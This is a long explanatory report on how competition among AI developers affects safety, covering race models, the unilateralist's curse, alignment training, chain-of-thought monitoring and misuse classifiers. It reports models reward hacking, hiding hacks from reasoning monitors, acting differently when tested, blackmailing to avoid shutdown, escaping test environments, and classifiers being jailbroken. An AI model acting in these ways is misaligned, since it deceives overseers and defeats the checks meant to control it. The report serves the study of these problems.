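*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company could cut its safety testing to release sooner, leading its rivals to do the same to keep up. All of them would end up with less safety than they wanted and about the same competitive positions as before. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal version of this argument.

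In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

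The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε*se* ÷ μ.
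- It had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and its project is now more dangerous in those cases, which costs it ε ÷ *n*.

The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ ÷ (*en*). If μ ÷ (*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ ÷ (*en*), which rises with the number of teams. In a crowded race a team will probably lose whatever it does, so it gives up little by making its own project more dangerous.

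Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with enmity set at 0.5. Cutting safety matters more than skill when μ is low, and less when μ is high.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
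|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams raise the risk in most of these cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Five teams are then safer than two, because only teams with low capability take risks, and the winner is less likely to have low capability when there are five teams.

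Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities are the safest in every column of the table. Knowledge becomes dangerous when a leader learns that a rival is close behind and cuts safety to stay ahead. "Racing to the Precipice" calls it surprising that more information increases the danger, and later work has challenged this result more than any other in the paper.

### What later models change

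*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), points out that in the original model a team with a tiny advantage is certain to win. The draft models two competitors and lets luck affect who wins. When small leads no longer decide the race, knowing everyone's capability is often safer than knowing only one's own, because competitors who discover that they are far apart in capability compete less. The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams that cut corners on safety.

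In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms race if the danger from outrunning safety research is low. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without outside rules because each wants to avoid a disaster that would end its own profits. At intermediate danger, either outcome is possible. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Openness about capabilities therefore reduces the danger in this model, the opposite of the 2013 result.

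Neither model can show the effect of adding competitors, because each has only two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of firms. Each firm in its model divides limited resources between speed and safety, and the industry as a whole spends more on speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect the result to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

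*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the competitive pressure on developers. In its model, each developer decides how much of its compute to devote to capability research. Using more improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of catastrophe for every developer. With two developers, each devotes 11% of its compute to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three developers, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%.

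The levels mean little, because the 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from another group's scenario. The direction also depends partly on how the model treats the risk from an added developer. Gan first assumes that adding a developer doesn't change total industry risk if everyone keeps the same pace, which isolates the effect on incentives. If each newcomer instead adds its own risk, developers may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

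One developer's restraint reduces risk less than a common rule would. In Gan's model of three developers, if one slows almost to a stop, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from all three slowing together, which fits the argument by Anthropic and others that one company cannot solve the problem alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to caution, because in their model its competitors should slow down too.

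Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace they would choose jointly if all of them published their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research added. But in practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and their publications reach foreign rivals. Gan models catastrophe as a loss of control, so the model leaves out the help that published findings would give to people who would misuse AI.

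Competition can make companies release AI systems too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. The firm that releases first wins customers, which can push both to release too early. But its release also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe, so each may prefer to wait while its rival takes the risk.

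### How well do the race models fit real developers?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such a race. In the experiment, 338 participants played in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one moved them one and a half, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

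The researchers had predicted that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. In unplanned analyses, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had just made one, other things equal. Players who fell behind also took more risks, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The study supports the idea that rivals copy each other's risks, but it did not test whether ten players behave differently from two, and its participants were not running companies.

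Being first may also be worth less than the models assume. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what a leader discovers, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. Choi and colleagues see more reasons for a lasting lead. A company with many users can learn from their prompts and corrections, its AI models can help it build the next ones, and customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. Over the past two years, rivals have followed leaders quickly, which favours the essay's view. If being first is worth less, each developer has less reason to cut back on safety, however many rivals it has.

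More developers adopted safety frameworks in 2025, which is evidence against the simplest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument. But a framework only states what a developer promises to do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work over the long term.

### The unilateralist's curse

An increase in the number of developers can cause harm even if nobody is racing and everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the step's value to society and acts if the estimate is positive. Because the estimates contain errors, the member who overestimates the value most decides what happens. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner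 who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done the same and hadn't. He believed that a few rabbits could do little harm.

Suppose several developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a similarly dangerous model. The true value of publishing is −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer has a probability *p* = 16% of wrongly seeing a benefit. The chance that at least one of *N* developers does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for accidents. That chance is 50% with four developers, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

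The curse is weaker for steps that are obviously bad. If the true value is −2, each developer has only a 2% chance of getting it wrong, and the chance that at least one of ten developers does is 21%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence or set a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimated value is above 1 instead of above 0. They can also defer to the group. If five developers voted on the harmful release above, a majority would approve it about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one would publish it alone.

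"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" considers the objection to its proposal that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would probably have opposed it. The paper replies that the curse matters less where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone. AI developers face pressures in both directions. Publishing weights can win users and prestige, which adds to the curse, while legal liability and export controls work against it.

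The unilateralist's curse can also block good plans. If a plan needs everyone's consent, one party who wrongly thinks it is harmful can stop it. An agreement that takes effect only when every developer signs therefore becomes harder to reach as the number of developers grows.

### When developers fail together

The formulas for accidents and for the curse assume that developers' errors are independent. But developers read the same research, hire from the same companies and often start from the same open weights, so a flaw in one model may be present in many others.

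Shared flaws change the pattern of harm more than the amount. If twenty developers each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is 0.4 a year whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one failure, usually only one. If all twenty developers depend on the same flawed method, the chance of any failure is only 2%, but all twenty fail together. Society may recover more easily from single failures and learn from each one, while a simultaneous failure leaves no working system to fall back on.

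Copying a safety method can therefore make every developer safer while making their remaining failures more alike. Choi and colleagues add that firms with similar technology face more pressure to release early. If one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to lose customers to a rival whose product works.

Safeguards still differ considerably between developers, as the tests of GLM-5.3 and Claude showed. These differences mean that some developers guard against misuse less well than others, but they also make it less likely that one jailbreak will defeat every model.

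### What misusers need besides a model

Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a model's answer. In the earlier illustration, the criminal who faced the weakest safeguard succeeded 80% of the time. If only one in ten people who got the answer could act on it, that rate would fall to 8%.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting access to the key resources that a harmful activity requires, which gives society another place to intervene. This works the same way whichever model a person used, so it lowers the harm from every model, with or without safeguards. A careless developer still increases total harm by the same proportion.

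Lack of skill may not remain much of an obstacle. In OpenAI's 2025 biology test, which asked about know-how that people usually learn by working in a lab, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A model that can explain why an experiment failed still cannot supply the materials. Fewer obstacles remain in cyberattacks, because the model can carry out much of the work itself.

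### Would fewer developers be better?

If there were fewer developers, accidents would have fewer possible sources, and people seeking to misuse AI would have fewer developers to try. Most of the race models also predict that developers would be more cautious, and regulators could more easily inspect five companies than fifty. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

But even a single developer would probably take too many risks, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A monopoly would also leave everyone dependent on one company's judgement and security. Choi and colleagues warn that if hospitals and banks rely on a few AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt all these institutions at once. Concentration also brings political dangers, since whoever controls the only powerful models has an advantage over everyone else. Bernardi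 and colleagues say the benefits of open development include spreading decision-making power and limiting market concentration. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who say that rules to slow the frontier could mainly protect the companies already there.

More developers can also mean more checking. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that open weights make it easier for outside researchers to find flaws in models. Competitors have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Customers who can switch developers also have some power to demand improvements.

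The extra safety research that comes with more developers may not offset the accident risk they add. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance a year of discovering a method that halves everyone's accident risk, and that all of them adopt it. The chance that at least one developer finds it is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty. Averaged over whether the method is found, the risk of an accident is about 8% with five developers and 20% with twenty. For research alone to make up the difference, it would have to make each developer in the larger group about four times as safe as each one in the smaller group.

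Who the developers are can matter more than how many there are. Removing a careful company does not reduce misuse if a careless one remains, and a new entrant can reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed could lead private competitors to behave more cautiously. They also find that, in markets with few firms, giving each firm more resources can improve safety, because the firms can then pursue both speed and caution.

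## Alignment training and research

Every developer wants a model that does what the developer intends, and much of the knowledge needed to train one is available in papers and free software. Alignment work should therefore spread to new developers more easily than measures that drive away customers. But some of this work depends on private data, experienced staff or access to a leading model.

### Writing down the intended behaviour

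Alignment training begins with a document describing how the model should act, including what it should do when a user's request conflicts with the developer's rules. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Writing such a document takes only a few people and almost no compute. Both companies have published theirs and let anyone reuse the text, so a new developer can edit an existing one.

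Experience of which rules a model misapplies is harder to copy. A newcomer has to learn this for itself, without the millions of users that let an established company learn it quickly.

### Training towards it

Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers. Human raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. In a variant called AI feedback, another model judges the answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human raters.

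OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early alignment training effort from 2022, used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Training the largest version took about 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, the model it started from.

Training today's agents also requires environments, which are simulated tasks, such as repairing a program, that software or another model grades. A new developer can copy the algorithms, download free training software and use an open-weight model as the grader, but it has to build or buy its own environments. Leading firms rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they do.

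In a training environment, a model can learn to earn a high grade without doing the task, for example by altering the tests its program is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. At AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom used open models to reproduce an Anthropic study of reward hacking. They told the models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit those weaknesses, but the models learned to do so during training.

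Golechha and colleagues then noticed that when they trained a model with a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting behaviour, the model's written reasoning stopped matching what it did. In a run without the penalty, the reasoning remained accurate. Two runs are not much evidence, but the result suggests that a developer could copy a standard training recipe and get a side effect it doesn't know to look for.

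### Testing for deception and reward hacking

Testers put a model in a situation where misbehaving would help it reach a goal, then count how often it misbehaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. In other experiments that year, models from across the industry blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure by frontier models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers.

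New developers can run many of these tests cheaply. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and a small team with ordinary access to a model can adapt published scenarios. Interpreting the results is harder, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

In November 2026, a researcher writing as peralice gave Claude models a task that offered an obvious way to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

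Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across all the tests, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it still cheated on a more ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a couple of days and is tentative, but it is a reason to treat reports of less cheating with care, because some of the improvement could come from models recognising the tests. One such report, covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), found that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

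OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that, for this reason, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Google has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise as tests. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes coding tasks set in the company's real alignment research code, where a misaligned model could tamper with safeguards such as the system that monitors its reasoning. The testers add no artificial weaknesses. A new developer could do the same with its own code, but outside testers would need a company to give them access.

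### Looking inside the model

A model's behaviour in tests can be misleading, so researchers also examine the numbers it computes internally. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as one that appears when the model makes a false statement. Other tools break these numbers down into many features that people can try to label. None of these tools yet gives a complete account of a model's aims.

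Probes need little compute, but labelling millions of features in a large model takes a lot. Both need access to the model's weights, which developers have for their own models and academics have for open-weight models. Google has published feature-labelling tools for its open Gemma models. A probe trained on one model usually has to be retrained for another, so followers can copy the method but have to redo the work. They also need researchers who can tell a real finding from an artefact, and there are few such researchers.

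### Watching the model in use

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this monitoring caught models subverting tests in coding tasks and deceiving users. The monitor was GPT-4o, which is older and weaker than the model it monitored, so a new developer doesn't need a frontier model as its monitor.

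Like a misuse classifier, the monitor is dependable only on servers the developer controls. It also requires staff to investigate alerts and continuous compute to read the reasoning.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), call this opportunity fragile and ask frontier developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If such techniques make models much better, competing developers will have a reason to adopt them, and monitoring the chain of thought will become less useful for everyone.

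### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also damage this kind of monitoring by accident. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

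Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought that reward hacking was declining.

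If there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The penalty would have mostly added concealed hacks and removed few of the open ones.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

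OpenAI had drawn the same basic lesson in March 2025, when it reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" taught the model to hide its intentions and did not stop most of the misbehaviour. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both later exposed models' reasoning to graders by mistake.

At Anthropic, the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, wrote in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this was at least the second such incident at the company. The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built an automated system to check its past training and found that it had made the same mistake with several released models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of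 accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models' reasoning, but says that harder-to-measure effects remain possible.

Preventing the error should take little work. Redwood guesses that someone could have noticed Anthropic's problem in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching it would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. One check is to read 100 random samples of what the grader sees. If 8% of samples include the reasoning, the chance of finding at least one is more than 99.9%. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. An automated test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the grade changes can cover far more samples.

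A new developer can therefore get the lesson and the test for free, but has to assign someone to apply the lesson and run the test. Leading firms with large safety teams failed to do this reliably, so a small company in a hurry could easily fail too.

Developers also keep some of the evidence private. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely supports OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small. The faulty grader scored only 1.5% of attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. But OpenAI did not publish the total amount of reinforcement learning because the figure is commercially sensitive, and 1.5% of a huge run could still be more training than most published experiments use. Redwood also warns that models trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its flaws. A follower that distils another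 company's model could inherit them in the same way, without any record of how they arose.

### Do followers adopt these methods?

Evidence on adoption is much thinner than evidence on the methods. In one of the broader comparisons, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from seven developers in China, the United States and France. Thirteen were open-weight and five proprietary. The tests covered seven kinds of risk, including dishonesty under pressure and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities.

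The lab sorted the results into three zones: green for models suitable for routine release, yellow for those that needed stronger protections, and red for those whose development or release should stop. No model reached the red zone. Most were green for deception and scheming, and the exceptions were certain reasoning models. The results are not direct evidence of how each company trained its models, and the tests ended in July 2025, when models were much weaker than today's. But the results show that a Chinese institute could run and publish such an assessment, partly with AISI's free software.

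A more recent paper, *Why do models task game*, examines DeepSeek v4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It finds that how likely DeepSeek's model is to game a task depends on what the model believes about oversight and the grader's ability. Reward hacking occurs in models from both leading developers and followers, but the 10% and 30% rates for Claude models can't be compared with rates for Chinese models because the published tests use different tasks.

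xAI entered the field relatively late, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's tests, their results and the protections it added. xAI had therefore adopted at least the form of reporting used by older rivals. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of such documents as uneven.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes a final training stage in which DeepSeek checked the model's whole response, including the written reasoning, for harmful content. OpenAI didn't publish a warning against this kind of training pressure until two months later. DeepSeek's approach shows that a follower can adopt one alignment method in a way that weakens another. Google's result gives DeepSeek and others a reason to change the practice, if they still use it.

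Alignment training has reduced capability only slightly where developers have published measurements. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language slightly reduced performance. These results are old, and they don't include the larger loss to a company that delays a release to investigate a suspicious result.

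### How alignment differs from misuse prevention

Alignment benefits the developer directly. A coding agent that fakes its test results is a bad product, so even a company with no interest in safety has a reason to fix the problem. A filter that stops criminals, by contrast, mainly protects other people and sometimes annoys paying customers.

This incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice. A company may lose sales if its model cheats openly, but not if the cheating goes undetected. The Google run shows how training against a visible fault can produce a hidden one. A developer under commercial pressure could therefore work hard on alignment and still neglect the failures that matter most as models become more powerful.

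The developer also suffers only part of the harm from a serious failure, and the risk adds up across developers. In 2026, agents at leading labs left their test environments and hacked outside companies, according to *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) and other reports. One company's good alignment work doesn't protect it from an accident at another unless the other company also adopts that work.

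Fine-tuning can also undo alignment training after a model is released. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety training, though less, so a company that adapts a model for customer service could damage its alignment by accident. Counts of frontier developers leave out such companies, even though each can produce a model that behaves differently from the one the original developer tested.

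### Does safety research need the frontier?

Anthropic has long argued that it needs to build frontier models to study their dangers. Some dangers seem to appear first in the newest models. In peralice's tests, the added line about a benchmark greatly changed the behaviour of Fable 5.2 but not of Fable 5.1, so research on the older model would have missed the effect. Frontier developers can also run tests in their own internal code, as Google does, and inspect reasoning they don't show to customers. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* profiles Bronson Schoen of the testing organisation Apollo Research, one of very few people outside the leading labs who read the raw reasoning that models produce during training.

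Leading firms publish a good deal of what they learn. Google (2025) reports publishing more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety, a category that covers much besides alignment. Leading firms' publications helped outsiders find the flaws in how reasoning was graded, and gave developers that follow them a chance to avoid those flaws.

But most of these examples show that researchers need access to frontier models, not that they need to build them. Peralice tested Fable 5.2 as an outsider within days of its release. AISI reproduced Anthropic's reward-hacking results on open models. Open-weight models are usually only months behind the frontier, so academics can study many frontier behaviours soon after they appear. The delay still matters, because a company may have deployed the model widely by then.

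Outside researchers can also work with developers directly. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI to place its evaluations inside the company. Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a way to measure which training pressures make misaligned behaviour more common. Rival companies can evidently collaborate on such research, though Apollo still depends on their permission.

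Critics of the argument for staying at the frontier reply that another leading developer speeds up the race. Most of the race models predict this, although in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model a competitor that credibly puts safety first can slow the others down. The argument also depends on how much safety research a frontier company does with its position. Cheng points out that Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists some of the company's highest-priority goals, has no goal for alignment.

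Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a more careful company with a 1% chance joins them. To keep the total risk unchanged, the newcomer's research would have to cut the others' risk by about a tenth, to 1.8% each. If the newcomer's arrival also made the others hurry, raising their risk to 2.5% each, the research would have to cut that by more than a quarter, and all five would have to adopt it.

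A discovery as useful as the lesson about written reasoning might meet the lower bar. Meeting the higher one looks difficult, because even the leading firms have applied that lesson unreliably. The case for a new company to start developing frontier models for safety's sake is therefore weak, especially if its researchers could get access to existing models instead. A company already at the frontier has a better case for staying, since its departure might not slow its rivals, but that case depends on the company publishing what it finds and letting outsiders check its models.

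## Classifiers and other safeguards against misuse

Safeguards are technical or access measures that make a model harder to misuse. A developer that hosts its model can train it to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers over requests and answers, check who its users are, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, ban people, and pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these safeguards and has to limit what the model can do.

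### Refusal training

Developers teach models to refuse using the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning they use for other alignment training, with examples of requests the model should decline. After that training, refusals add almost nothing to the expense of running the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that this training changes a model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability. A jailbreak that gets past the refusal can therefore recover most of what the model knows. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried 5,681 jailbreaks about chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and refusal training alone blocked 14% of them. The researchers had excluded attacks that failed against a model with no refusal training, so the figure doesn't show how well refusals work against people who simply ask.

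### How a misuse classifier works

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic added two classifiers to the model. The input classifier reads each request. The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off when the score passes a threshold.

To build the classifiers, the team wrote rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules allow an explanation of school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote sample requests and answers of both kinds. Software translated and reworded the samples and added known jailbreaks, so that the training data would include the same harmful request in many forms. Finally, the team fine-tuned language models on these samples to distinguish allowed content from blocked content. When a new danger appears, the developer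 can add a rule and generate new samples.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals for several collections of ordinary requests, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on real multi-turn conversations.

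### How well Anthropic's classifiers resisted attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

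Universal jailbreaks matter because making such a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers. The team then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, which blocked over 95% of the 5,681 attempts, most of which had defeated refusal training. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and needed 23.7% more compute than running the model alone. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the early version, and Sharma and colleagues tested the practical one only with automated attacks. When Anthropic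 opened a demonstration guarded by similar classifiers to the public in February 2025, participants spent thousands of hours attacking it and found a universal jailbreak.

One participant in the original programme also seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A developer that copies the classifier can still make this kind of mistake in the surrounding software.

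*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. The old output classifier judged answers without seeing the question, so the team replaced it with an "exchange" classifier that reads both together. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute. To save compute, the team put a smaller classifier in front that passed only the most suspicious tenth of traffic to the larger one.

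In the final version, a probe does that first check. It uses numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores makes the system more accurate.

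The team tested each version by paying people to attack it. The table shows the number of serious jailbreaks, meaning those that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | Serious holes | Compute (previous system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
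| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 serious holes on average, so finding one is close to what would be expected. At the previous system's rate, the average would be 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

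Paid testers missed a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, which outside experts found with a lot of effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final version in about 1,700 hours of attacks.

Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable, so the attacker gets worse help. Cunningham and colleagues tested two known jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They expect attackers to find jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

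### What the classifiers cost users and small developers

A classifier with a false-refusal rate of 0.38% blocks 3,800 of every million legitimate requests, whereas the early version, at 44%, would have blocked about 440,000. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. Some of those were presumably real attempts at misuse, so it would have blocked at most 500 legitimate requests per million.

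The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues measured their own copy of the previous system and found that it refused only 0.073% of traffic.

Most blocked requests are probably innocent, because so few people are trying to build a weapon. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 500 requests, including 95% of the dangerous ones. About 490 of the blocked requests would be innocent. Scientists also face more than their share of false refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for others. If all 500 blocked requests came from the 1% of traffic about chemistry and biology, the classifier would block 5% of requests in those fields.

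For a small developer, compute is now the cheap part of this safeguard. If a company spends $10 million a year running its model, the 2025 system would add about $2.4 million. The final version would add about $83,000, less than 1% of the bill, if it needs 3.5% as much compute as the 2025 system.

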